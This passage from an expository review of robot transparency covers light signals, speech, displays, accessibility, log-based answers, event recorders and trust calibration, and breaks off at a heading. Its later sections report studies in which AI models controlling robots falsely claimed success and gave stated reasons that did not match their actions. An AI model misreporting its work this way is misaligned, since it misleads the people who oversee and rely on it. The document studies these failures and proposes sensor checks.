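In the second study, 42 people, most of whom had little experience of robots, watched nine videos of CoBot in ambiguous situations. In one, someone had taken the coffee from its basket, and it stood motionless outside an office, waiting for confirmation that the job was done. The videos had no speech and no readable screen. After each one, participants chose between four explanations, so guessing would give 25%. Those who saw the lights were right 75.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those who saw the same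 scenes with the lights off. The signals also worked in situations they had not been designed for, such as charging. People who saw the lights reported a bigger rise in their trust in robots, although the two groups did not differ in how much they trusted robots overall.

In the third study, which measured behaviour, CoBot stood at a lift in a university building with a message on its screen asking people to press the "up" button. Its lights were either off or showing the blue "waiting" signal, and an observer recorded whether passers-by pressed the button. The researchers left out people who approached from behind and could not see the screen.

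| Floor | Helped, lights on | Helped, lights off |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 8 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |

The difference is statistically significant, but most of it comes from one floor. On the other two floors together, 10 of 20 people helped with the lights on and 6 of 20 with them off. It is also unclear why the lights helped. People may have understood the blue pulse as a request, or it may simply have made them look at the robot, whose screen already showed the request. A third condition with a meaningless light would have separated the two explanations. Either way, a hospital robot's written request works better if something draws people's eyes to it.

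### An LED strip against a small humanoid

CoBot's studies compared lights with no lights. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared lights with a much more expressive channel. Their wheeled robot used either its built-in LED strip or a NAO, a small humanoid that rode on top and could speak, point and turn its head. In each case the robot sent five messages. One meant that it was idle, for which the strip pulsed green and the humanoid sat down. The others were:

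| Message | LED strip | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | White, two pulses a second | Waves: "Excuse me. I need assistance!" |
| About to turn left | Yellow light moving along the strip | Looks and points left: "Turning left." |
| Error | Red, one pulse a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and reports an error |
| Path blocked | Red, one pulse a second | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it |

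The researchers ran the comparison twice. Online, 97 people (after three failed the attention checks) watched short videos. At the Deutsches Museum in Munich, 139 visitors watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30, while a researcher triggered the signals by remote control. Both sets of participants chose what each signal meant from a list and rated how hard it was to understand. The share of people who recognised each message, with both settings combined, was as follows:

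| Message | LED strip | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The turn signal imitated a car's familiar indicator, yet two thirds of people did not recognise it on a robot. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that such a light loses its meaning away from traffic. The humanoid's advantage is harder to explain, because its signals combined speech, gesture and gaze. A loudspeaker that said "Turning left" might have worked nearly as well for much less money.

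Recognition was much worse in person. The mean legibility score (the proportion of correct answers) fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, and the LED strip's score fell most. Schreiter and colleagues attributed the drop to noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles. Online participants could also replay the videos, and they were different people from the museum participants, so physical presence may not explain the whole drop.

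Its exact size is uncertain too, because the averages are hard to reconcile with the results for single messages. The humanoid scored 0.55 overall, but if three of its five messages scored 0.85, 0.77 and 0.91, the other two would have to average about 0.11. Even so, the direction of the result is a reason for caution about testing a robot's signals only on video, as Baraka and Veloso did in their second study.

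### Trouble, but not the remedy

The LED strip used the same red pulse for "error" and "path blocked", and 77% of people took it to mean an error in both cases. They were right that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from the light whether the robot needed a technician or somebody to move a forklift truck.

A smaller proportion chose "error" for the blocked path with the humanoid (54% when it spoke and 28% when it only gestured) than with the lights. These results can't show which version was better at getting the path cleared, because "path blocked" was not among the possible answers. Someone who understood "Please clear the obstacle in front of me" had to choose between "an error occurred" and "tried to get attention", both of which are reasonable. A better test would ask people what they should do next, or leave the forklift truck there and see whether anyone moves it.

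Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are "equally effective" for simple, safety-critical states such as errors, and recommend lights for system status and richer signals for a robot's intentions. Their own test contradicts the claim that lights are equally effective for errors. 77% of people understood the error light, while 91% understood the humanoid's error message, a statistically significant difference. People also rated the humanoid's message as easier to understand.

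A light is still a good way to show that a robot has a problem, though it shouldn't be the only way. The gap was far smaller for errors than for turns or requests for attention, and a light is cheap, silent and visible for as long as the fault lasts.

### Is there an agreed colour code?

Different states often share the same signal. *Human-Robot Communication*, a review of light signals on robots, identifies four states that robots show with lights (blocked, error, seeking interaction and not seeking interaction). It finds that the same combinations of colour, pattern and speed are used for more than one of these states, and it recommends standard signals.

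Red for trouble is the closest to an agreed convention. There is much less agreement on other colours, and blue is the clearest example. Pollmann, in *Operation mode on*, a design pattern published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, recommends a steady white, light yellow or light blue light to show that a robot is switched on. On CoBot, a pulsing soft blue light is a request for help, and on NEO, blue means that an operator may take over, so a person who learned what blue means on one of these robots would misread it on the other.

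Pollmann's pattern also calls for a dedicated status light that is independent of other channels and behaves consistently when the robot is on, off or on standby. Users then don't have to work out whether a glow means "on", "charging" or "listening". The pattern is rated "tentative", so it is a considered proposal rather than a tested rule.

Staff at robot makers often know where their company's signalling conventions fall short. For *How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots*, Bacula, Mercer and colleagues (2022) worked with the manufacturer of the OTTO 100, a box-shaped vehicle that carries goods round factories. "Low DOF" means the robot can move in only a few ways, so it cannot gesture. A company-wide survey led the researchers to add two states the lights had not shown before, "blocked" and "idle". They then tested three styles of light in a scenario based on a customer's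 site, where forklift trucks and robots kept blocking each other at a corner.

All participants preferred the new lights to the factory default, but no style was best overall. Lights that swept round the robot were clearest for "blocked" because they drew attention. A pulsing "heartbeat" was best for "at goal" because it looks the same from every side. For turns, people preferred lights like a car's indicators because they were familiar. In the museum study, few people recognised a turn signal modelled on cars. Both findings can be true, because people can prefer a signal to the alternatives even if they would not have understood it unprompted.

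The new styles also showed more states than the default did, so part of their advantage may come from the extra information. A maker could improve a robot by giving "blocked" its own signal before deciding whether the light should sweep or pulse.

### Robots that report their plans aloud

Unlike a light, speech can explain why a problem occurred and how to fix it. In experiments with Wortham and Rogers's "muttering" robot, speech improved people's understanding but had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot.

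A talking robot also makes people feel that they understand it, whether or not they do. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham reports that speech greatly increased the confidence of people who watched the robot on video. But the accuracy of people's understanding did not exceed 59% in any of his experiments, with speech or a display. He suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Anyone testing a spoken message should therefore check what listeners understood instead of asking whether it was clear.

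A robot's appearance can also interfere with the message. When Wortham gave the robot a simple bee-like cover, people looked at it more closely and understood it better, but they paid less attention to the display of its plan, and the display helped them less.

A spoken report also has to be short, so the order of its contents matters. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) uses the example of an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. Participants read the robot's plan one step at a time in 12 scenarios and guessed what it was doing. When the software gave the most informative steps first, 85% of guesses were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. To reach the same accuracy, participants needed half the plan when the steps started from the end, and nearly all of it when they started from the beginning.

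CoBot's delivery illustrates why. "Driving to the lift" describes the next step but fits almost any job in the building, while "Taking a package to room 3201" immediately identifies the task. The participants read these messages on a screen, and a short report would probably matter even more to people listening in a noisy corridor.

### Floor displays and augmented reality

A floor display puts the message where people are about to walk. *What Is the Robot Thinking?* compared three displays for people assembling parts beside a robot arm: lights on the arm, a screen with a live simulation of the workspace, and a display built into the floor. Feedback cut the average time people spent blocking the robot by at least 12%. People cleared blockages about 20% faster with the floor display than with the other two, while the lights on the arm helped them avoid causing blockages.

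A hospital robot would have to carry its projector around, which raises problems that do not arise in a fixed workspace. Sunlight can wash out the picture, a trolley may be in the way, and people behind the robot will not see it. Projection is best suited to showing where the robot is about to go, for instance with an arrow across a junction, and less suited to showing battery levels or faults.

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a camera picture or a headset's view, so a message can appear to float beside the robot it describes. To test the R5's phone app, Rotsidis and colleagues had 45 people watch the robot for at least three minutes, about half of them with the app. They expected the app to give people a more accurate understanding of the robot, but their questionnaire measured impressions. App users rated the robot as more alive (3.27 out of 5, against 2.39), livelier (4.14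 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The groups did not differ significantly on the other eight questions. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the app, so these figures need some caution. The higher "alive" rating may not be an improvement, since the display was meant to reveal how a machine works.

Augmented reality is more promising for people who look after several robots. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs, with tablets, to move objects using nine small robots. Each student tried four versions of the display:

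- no information about the robots
- labels attached to each robot in the camera picture, giving its direction and status
- panels at the side of the screen, with an icon for every robot and a flashing red mark for faults
- labels and panels together

The labels were best for understanding what the robots were doing, and the panels were best for overall trust and low frustration. Participants preferred to have both. However, the teams scored about the same number of points with every version, including the one with no information. Patel and colleagues suspect that the teams' growing skill over four games hid any difference.

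Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, 2021) repeated the comparison with 14 people who controlled simulated robots through a web browser. Having both displays again came first, and labels alone came second. Participants found the side panels the most cumbersome, and 13 of the 14 named the status on the robots as the most useful feature. The scores again did not differ significantly. In the earlier study, people also had to walk among the robots without bumping into them or each other, which may have left them less attention for the labels.

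A label is easy to connect with the right robot but is visible only while that robot is in the picture, so a dispatcher looking at the third floor would miss a fault on the seventh. A hospital's control room therefore needs a panel that covers every robot, so that dispatchers notice faults. It also needs the labels when dispatchers deal with those faults, because with the panel alone they have to match an icon to a machine.

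### Colour blindness, hearing, dementia, language and noise

Every channel excludes some users, and colour is no exception. Roughly one man in twelve of northern European descent, and far fewer women, have trouble telling red from green. They may confuse the museum robot's green pulse for "idle" with its red pulse for "error". A different rhythm, position or shape solves the problem. CoBot's progress bar is readable in any colour because its height shows the progress. Baraka and Veloso made sure that nobody in their video study was colour-blind, so the 75.7% applies only to people with ordinary colour vision.

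Blind people can't see a light or a screen, and people with hearing loss may miss speech and tones. The simplest remedy is to make every urgent message both visible and audible. People usually lose hearing at high pitches first, so more older patients will hear a low tone than a shrill beep. Flashing lights can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. The usual advice is to use no more than three flashes a second, and the pulses on CoBot and the museum robot are slower than that.

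A colour code is a poor choice for a person with dementia, who would have to remember what the colour means. A short, concrete sentence in the same words every time is more likely to work, but an unexpected voice in a corridor may frighten someone who does not realise it comes from a machine. The robot should therefore ask staff for help where it can, and ask patients only to keep clear. These recommendations are based on reasoning rather than experiments. Schreiter and colleagues recruited museum visitors, people at an industrial fair and social media users, who may differ a good deal from patients on a ward.

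Speech and text also work only for people who understand the language. Repeating a sentence in three languages takes three times as long, and the listener will probably have walked past before the third. A screen can show a picture beside the words, such as a bed with an arrow. The phone app can use the language the phone's owner has chosen.

A busy ward drowns out speech, and a robot that talks all night wakes patients. *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard* (2024) tested the sounds of robots' motors and moving parts with 182 participants, and found that these sounds made people more uncomfortable and more distracted. But people also use sound to work out where a robot is. In an experiment with 30 people, Nwagwu, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Sound Resound*, found signs that adding sound made a robot easier to locate. A reasonable compromise would be a quiet sound while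 the robot is moving, and speech only when someone needs to act.

### Choosing channels for the stopped robot

Suppose the hospital robot is taking medication to Ward 4 and a parked bed blocks the corridor. It is driving itself, its battery is at 30% and none of its components has failed. All four items have a value, but people in different places need different parts of them:

| Item | Light | Screen on the robot | Speech | Nurse's phone | Technician's page |
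|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Nothing | "Driving itself. No operator connected." | Nothing unless it changes | Nothing unless it changes | Operating mode and time of last change |
| Battery | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Can finish this delivery and return" | 30%, 150 Wh, battery wear |
| Errors | Red pulse | "The way is blocked. Please move the bed." | The same words | "Stopped near Lift B. A bed is in the way." | How often robots stop at this spot |
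| Task plan | Nothing | "Delivery to Ward 4" | Nothing | "Arriving about 14:10, later if the lift is busy" | Every step, with times |

The light is meant only to make people look at the screen. It turns red as soon as the robot stops and stays red until the path is clear. The robot speaks only when somebody comes within a few metres, and only once to each person or group, because repeating itself in an empty corridor would disturb patients in the nearest rooms. The nurse can see the stop on her phone straight away, but the phone should interrupt her only if the delivery will be late.

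The robot does not show its battery level on the light or the screen because the level does not affect what people in the corridor should do. If the delay used up the robot's battery margin, the level would affect them, and the screen would need to show where the medication was going instead.

If a remote operator connects while the bed is still there, "operator in control" and "path blocked" are both true, and the light needs a ranking like CoBot's. For people standing nearby, the most urgent fact is that the robot may be about to move, so this order makes sense:

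1. About to move, or an operator is taking over
2. Blocked or broken down
3. Waiting for someone to load or unload it
4. Making normal progress

The light should therefore change from the red pulse to a separate movement signal while the robot says, "An operator is now driving this robot and can see and hear you. Please keep clear." The same signal should come on for a few seconds when somebody moves the bed and the robot is ready to set off by itself. The mother at the airport got no such warning before the cleaning robot moved.

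## Questions users can ask, and whether the answers are true

A fixed display shows only the information its designers expected users to need. The screen in the corridor can show a nurse that a bed is in the way, but half an hour later she may want to know why the medication was late. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions that the delivery robot CoBot could not answer on its screen, such as "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" Winfield and colleagues add a hypothetical question for a care robot: "what would you do if I fell down?"

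A robot needs a record of past events to answer questions about them. A "why" question also requires the reasons behind a decision, and a "what if" question requires software that can work out what the robot would do in an imaginary situation. A language model can answer all of these questions fluently without the record, the reasons or the software, so people also need a way to check the answers.

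### Answering from the robot's log

In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) used CoBot's log files, which developers keep to find bugs, as the robot's memory. CoBot runs on ROS and records every message its programs exchange, on more than 50 topics at 60 messages a second. To answer questions about time and distance, the system needs only two of these topics, the robot's position and its task status. It turns them into an index of past tasks, with each task's start time, type, details, duration and distance.

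Suppose a user asks, "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" The system answers in four steps:

1. **Label the words.** A statistical model marks "how long" as a quantity, "usually" as an operation, "escort" as a task and "the lab" as a destination. It ignores words that don't matter.
2. **Work out what they mean.** The system looks up each phrase in a store of earlier meanings, where "usually" may stand for an average and "the lab" for room F3201. If "long" had meant time in nine earlier questions and distance in one, the system would give time a probability of 0.9. It asks the user about phrases it has never met and remembers the answer.
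3. **Search the log.** The system selects the escort tasks that ended at F3201 and averages their durations. It can also find the largest, smallest or total value, and an earlier version could count records, list them or check whether any exist.
4. **Give the answer with its evidence.** Perera and Veloso call this a checkable answer.

When asked about its shortest task, CoBot answers "42 seconds" and adds the date, the office it started from at 1:41:01 pm, the office it passed at 1:41:16 and the one it reached at 1:41:43. Anyone who was in the corridor at the time can compare this with what they saw.

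One of the paper's examples shows why it is useful to include evidence in an answer. When asked how long it has spent escorting people, the robot reports 14 tasks, a total of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.5 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so somebody probably swapped two digits. A reader can spot the error only because the answer includes the total and the number of tasks. The shortest escort took four seconds, which is hardly long enough to escort anyone, so the log may include cancelled tasks, which would make the average too low.

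To test the system, Perera and Veloso collected 140 questions from 20 people and kept the 133 that were grammatical and matched one of the operations. The labelling step had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrong labels lower the score. The store of meanings started empty, so at first the robot had to ask about almost everything. By the end it made fewer than two errors in every seven questions, counting each request for clarification as an error. People kept using new phrases, so the robot would never have stopped asking.

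This evaluation measured whether the system understood questions, not whether people checked the answers or found them helpful. The system can't explain why CoBot was late. If it finds no record of a delivery, the delivery may have happened while logging was off, so "I have no record of that" is a safer answer than "No".

### Telling the same trip in different ways

A technician may want every turn of a route, and a visitor only how far the robot has come. Veloso and her colleagues Rosenthal and Selvaraj developed a method called verbalisation, which turns a robot's route into sentences with three adjustable settings:

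| Setting | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | From map coordinates to the names of rooms and corridors |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | From one sentence for the whole route to one for every stretch |
| Locality | The part of the route | Everything, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark |

In one example, CoBot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. Its detailed account of the trip, meant for a researcher, begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues with the lift, a bridge, the kitchen and another corridor. Someone who only walked with the robot on the seventh floor gets a single sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

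The researchers generated narrations for 24 routes using all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest kind averaged 10 to 18. The settings therefore work as intended, but the researchers did not ask anyone in this test whether the narrations were useful.

Verbalisation can also produce a false account. The software works from a route plan and does not distinguish between routes the robot will take and routes it has taken. If CoBot planned to cross the bridge but had to turn back, a narration based on the plan would still include the crossing. A report about the past should therefore use the logged positions. The published sentence templates also have no phrase for waiting, so a robot that stood at the lift for ten minutes would report only that it took the lift. To answer "What happened by the elevator?", the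 software would need to add stops, requests for help and failures from the log.

### Why this and not that?

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. A nurse who asks "Why did you take the east lift?" may mean "Why didn't you take Lift B, which is closer?" Researchers call this a contrastive question. A robot with planning software can answer it by planning the trip again with Lift B as a requirement and comparing the costs. The figures for a hospital delivery might be:

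| | East lift | Lift B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 min | 3 min |
| Expected wait | 1 min | 7 min |
| Ride | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 8 min | 11 min |

The robot can then reply, "The east lift was about 3 minutes quicker because Lift B had a queue." It can also work out what would have changed its decision. Lift B takes 4 minutes plus the wait, so the robot would have chosen it if the wait had been under 4 minutes.

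The software needs to store the estimates it used to choose the lift. If it recalculates an hour later, when Lift B is free, the new estimates will show that Lift B is quicker and won't explain the choice. The answer must also account for any penalties the planner added to the travel times. Suppose Lift B would have taken 7 minutes and the east lift 8, but the planner added a 5-minute penalty to Lift B for driving through a waiting room, which raised its total to 12. The robot would still choose the east lift, but "It was quicker" would be false. It should answer that it was avoiding the waiting room.

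Software can do something similar for a behaviour tree. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) presents a method that uses the tree and a model of the robot's state to find which facts would have changed the robot's action if they had been different. The same approach could answer "What would you do if I fell?" by setting "person on the floor" to true and finding which branch would run. If the tree doesn't check for a person on the floor, the true answer is that the robot would carry on as before, which a family would want to know before relying on the robot.

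The same paper compared this method with two language models. Both, especially the smaller one, repeatedly gave reasons that had not caused the robot's decision, and sometimes cited variables that did not exist. On average, they were between 4.5 and 45.8 times slower than the tree-based method. Larger models may well do better, but their answers would still need checking, whereas the tree-based method can cite only facts that the software contains.

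### When a language model writes the answer

When a robot tells a nurse "I waited because the lift was busy", the explanation may come from a log entry or from a language model's guess, based on lifts often being busy. The nurse can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Designers can reduce the guessing by giving the model a record of the robot's activity. The hospital patrol robot in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* passes the language model a description of what the robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes. This record covers "Why did you just stop?" but not a question about this morning. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a robot that works with a person to inspect parts. Its software retrieves facts from the robot's structured records, and the language model then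 puts them into sentences.

The kind of record a language model receives can affect how much it invents when explaining a robot's behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models invented far less when given the decision path, the sequence of tests that led to an action. When given information about states instead, they sometimes invented more than when given nothing about the robot's behaviour, apparently because having no such information made them more cautious. The study also found no significant link between how much a model invented and how well it predicted the robot's next action, so a robot whose forecasts are usually right may still give false reasons for them.

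### Does the robot do what its text describes?

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Newer versions first write a short text, such as "Now I need to pick up the soup". This text is suitable as a live task plan for users only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the robot's behaviour.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a simulated robot arm whose text correctly named the soup while its gripper reached for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the text was always right, and most failures came from the movements. The researchers therefore had the robot's AI model generate ten sequences of movements, simulated the result of each, and used a second AI model to find one that matched the text. This helped most when the camera angle and background changed, where the robot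 succeeded in 45% of attempts, over 17 percentage points more than with the next-best method. But a real robot would need a good simulation of its surroundings to do the same.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch directly. They ran a model called DeepThinkVLA through 1,509 simulated tasks and picked out the texts that stated an intention to grasp or release something. They then checked whether the gripper moved by more than 2 mm during the next ten steps of movement:

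- In 9.0% of cases, it moved as stated.
- In 14.9%, it moved the opposite way.
- In 76.1%, it did not move noticeably.

Not every case in the last group is an error, since the text may mention a grasp while the arm is still moving toward the object. The second group is harder to excuse, because when the text indicated a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. The robot still completed 79% of its tasks, so a robot can complete most of its tasks even when its stated intentions poorly predict its next movement.

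The researchers also replaced the model's text in 100 tasks to see whether it mattered:

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct description | 89% |
| Its own, with the stated actions reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences from the model's own text was statistically significant. Changing the text altered some gripper movements, but not in the direction the new words suggested. Karnik and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same model that found a somewhat stronger link between its text and its actions. In that study, the actions depended on which objects the text named, but not on the order of the steps.

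Other models do respond to their reasoning text. When Karnik and colleagues corrected the reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, during simulated drives, its collision rate in 300 difficult scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 scenes, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. In one scene, the model's text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left. Replacing it with text about the yellow arrow for the turn made the car slow down. Faithfulness therefore needs to be tested in each model, and a result from a car does not carry over to a kitchen robot.

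A text can also improve a robot's performance without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used 200 samples to compare a driving model with a version given extra training to drive better. The extra training often improved the predicted route even where a human judge found the reasoning no better, or worse.

The researchers then used AI to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 road scenes. In one, a model's written explanation was to slow down, but its planned route involved speeding up. The best model, which the researchers had trained for consistency, gave a suitable explanation and a matching manoeuvre in only five scenes (7.6%). The others did so in about three (4.5%), a difference of only two scenes. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so the scenes were unusually hard for them.

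Agreement between a robot's words and movements does not prove that the words are faithful. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can write a perfectly consistent text and compute its action in some other way. Reliable agreement may be enough for a bystander who wants to know where the robot is going, but an investigator who needs the cause of an accident cannot rely on it.

### When robots wrongly report success

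An AI model that controls a robot can also be wrong about whether it has finished. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 AI models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The models saw only the robot's camera picture and received no signal that an action had worked. They had to end each task with a report, which software compared with the true state of the home. These are four of the models:

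| Model | Reached the goal | Ended with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 69.9% |

In the ten models the researchers examined closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress. Some models also failed to report real successes. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal 399 times, but in 201 of those cases it continued until it ran out of steps and never reported anything.

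Real robots usually have more feedback than this. When the researchers told the models whether a path was blocked or an object was out of reach, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's fell by less than 4.

Newer models still make false claims, but fewer of them. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each, and used a hidden program to judge the results. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failures. Claude Opus 5 was tested with two different sets of supporting software. With the first, it succeeded in 49.3% of attempts and falsely claimed success in 34.2% of its failures. With the second, the figures were 45.3% and 26.8%.

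Someone who reads "Done" needs to know how often that message is wrong. Astra succeeded 55 times and failed 20 times, and it falsely claimed success in 3 of the failures. If it also reported all its successes, 3 of its 58 success messages were false, or about 5%. On the same assumption, about a quarter of Opus 5's success messages were false. A robot that fails often can therefore have an unreliable "Done" message even if it admits to most of its failures.

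*From Language to Action* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller test. Every model that failed at running a simulated robot also treated a failure as a success at least once.

Asking another language model to check the report may not help much unless it has evidence from outside the report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied software agents, not robots. The AI judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. On a set of tasks where the agents left no such message, the best judge scored 0.54 at distinguishing false success from real success, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

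### Comparing claims with measurements

For a robot, that evidence can come from sensors and other records that the language model did not write:

| The robot's claim | What to compare it with | What to show if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Picked up the packet" | Gripper width and the weight it is holding | "May have missed the packet. Checking again." |
| "Delivered to Ward 4" | Position, drawer weight and the badge that opened the drawer | "Drawer opened on Ward 4, but the packet is still inside." |
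| "Stopped because of a bed" | Distance readings and the rule that stopped the robot | "Stopped at 14:02. Cause unknown." |

The message should claim only what the sensors can support, such as "Packet removed at 14:10 with a staff badge".

If a language model writes the robot's answer, ordinary software can check each place, time and number in it against the log before anyone sees it. If something doesn't match, the robot can use a plain template instead. This check will not catch a false cause, since both facts in "I stopped because the bed was there" can be true even if a motor fault caused the stop. The software should therefore include a reason only if the log contains one, and otherwise report only the facts.

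The nurse shouldn't have to read all this evidence each time. A short answer with a "How do you know?" button would let her see the log entries when something seems wrong. The button could also show how old the entries are and whether any are missing.

### An event recorder for disputes

Suppose a delivery robot hits a patient's ankle. The robot's explanation is that she stepped into its path, but she says she was standing still. The manufacturer wrote the software that produced the explanation and may have to pay if the robot was at fault, so the patient has good reason to want other evidence.

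In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argue that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant data on the robot's internal state. Investigators could then reconstruct what happened without relying on the robot's explanation or witnesses' memories.

Winfield and colleagues later set out what such a recorder could store. A basic one captures the scene around the robot. A better one stores sensor readings, users' commands and the signals sent to the motors, all with the date and time. The most detailed ones add the robot's high-level decisions and the reasons for them.

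In the case of the patient's ankle, the distance sensor might show an obstacle 40 cm ahead for two seconds while the motors kept running. That would contradict the robot's explanation, and the recorded decisions might show whether the software failed to detect her or detected her and kept going. If a remote operator was driving, the record should also include the operator's commands, the delay in the video they saw and the exact time they took over.

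Recording the reasons for a robot's actions is harder when the robot runs on a learned model. If the recorder stores only the text that the model wrote, the record contains the model's explanation but doesn't show whether it is true. It would be better to also store the camera images and the model's exact version and settings. Investigators could then rerun the model with one thing changed, such as the patient's position, and see whether its action changes.

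A recorder is useful in a dispute only if neither side can secretly change it. It should run separately from the main computer, so that a crash doesn't stop it, and lock the data from the relevant period after a collision. People other than the manufacturer should also be able to read it. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) presents ways to condense long recordings into summaries for people who review failures. Such summaries save time, but the original data has to remain available in case somebody disputes one.

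The recorder may also store pictures of patients, visitors and private rooms. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a hospital cleaning robot logs its decisions but no personal data. This protects people's privacy, but without pictures it may be impossible to tell whether the patient stepped forward. One compromise is to keep the pictures for a few minutes and then overwrite them unless there is a collision, an emergency stop or a complaint. People on the ward would then need a simple way to complain before the pictures are overwritten.

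## Effects on trust, oversight and correct use

Accurate information about a robot's state helps only if it leads people to make better decisions. Designers often expect it to do this by increasing trust, but people who trust a robot may still misuse it. For example, a nurse who accepts a robot may rely on it for a delivery it will miss. There is some evidence that information does increase trust. In *Robot transparency and employees acceptance* (2025), transparency made employees more accepting of robots by increasing their "cognition-based trust", which is based on what people know about a robot's competence rather than how they feel about it.

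Experiments on transparency measure up to four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A quiz, or people's own rating of how well they understand | The nurse knows the robot is waiting for a lift |
| Reported trust | A questionnaire | She says she would trust it with medication |
| Reliance that fits the robot's ability | Whether people depend on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong | She waits for a robot that will arrive, and sends a porter if it won't |
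| Task performance | Time, errors or completed tasks | The medication arrives on time |

One outcome can improve without the others. For example, a nurse may understand why the robot is stuck but still get the medication late because no porter is free.

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured all four outcomes in one online experiment. They analysed data from 140 people, who each went on three missions to search eight buildings in a simulated town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear "died", and the team had to start the search again.

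About half the participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera, which sometimes missed gunmen and called a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave only a verdict. Others added how confident they were ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what each sensor had found. These are the results for the faulty robot:

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor findings |
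|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, self-rated (out of 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except the share of advice that people followed. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any of the five measures.

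The share of advice followed is a poor measure of good reliance because it counts good and bad advice together. The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that. Combining the published averages gives a rough estimate of what changed. Without explanations, people followed about 78% of the good advice and 57% of the bad. With confidence figures, they followed about 96% of the good advice and only 28% of the bad. (This assumes that each group heard the same proportion of bad advice, which restarted missions may have altered a little.)

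The trust scores are harder to interpret. The faulty robot scored 6.15 for trust in its ability when it reported its confidence, almost the same as the perfect robot's 6.18. That looks too high for a robot that is wrong one time in six. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot because the explanations made it more useful. The questionnaire alone can't settle this, but the decisions show that people used the robot well.

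The understanding scores also call for caution because people rated their own understanding. Those who saw only a confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage contains no information about this. They could not have told a technician that the camera was broken. A similar figure might be enough for a nurse who only has to choose between waiting and sending a porter.

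### Confidence shown while the robot works

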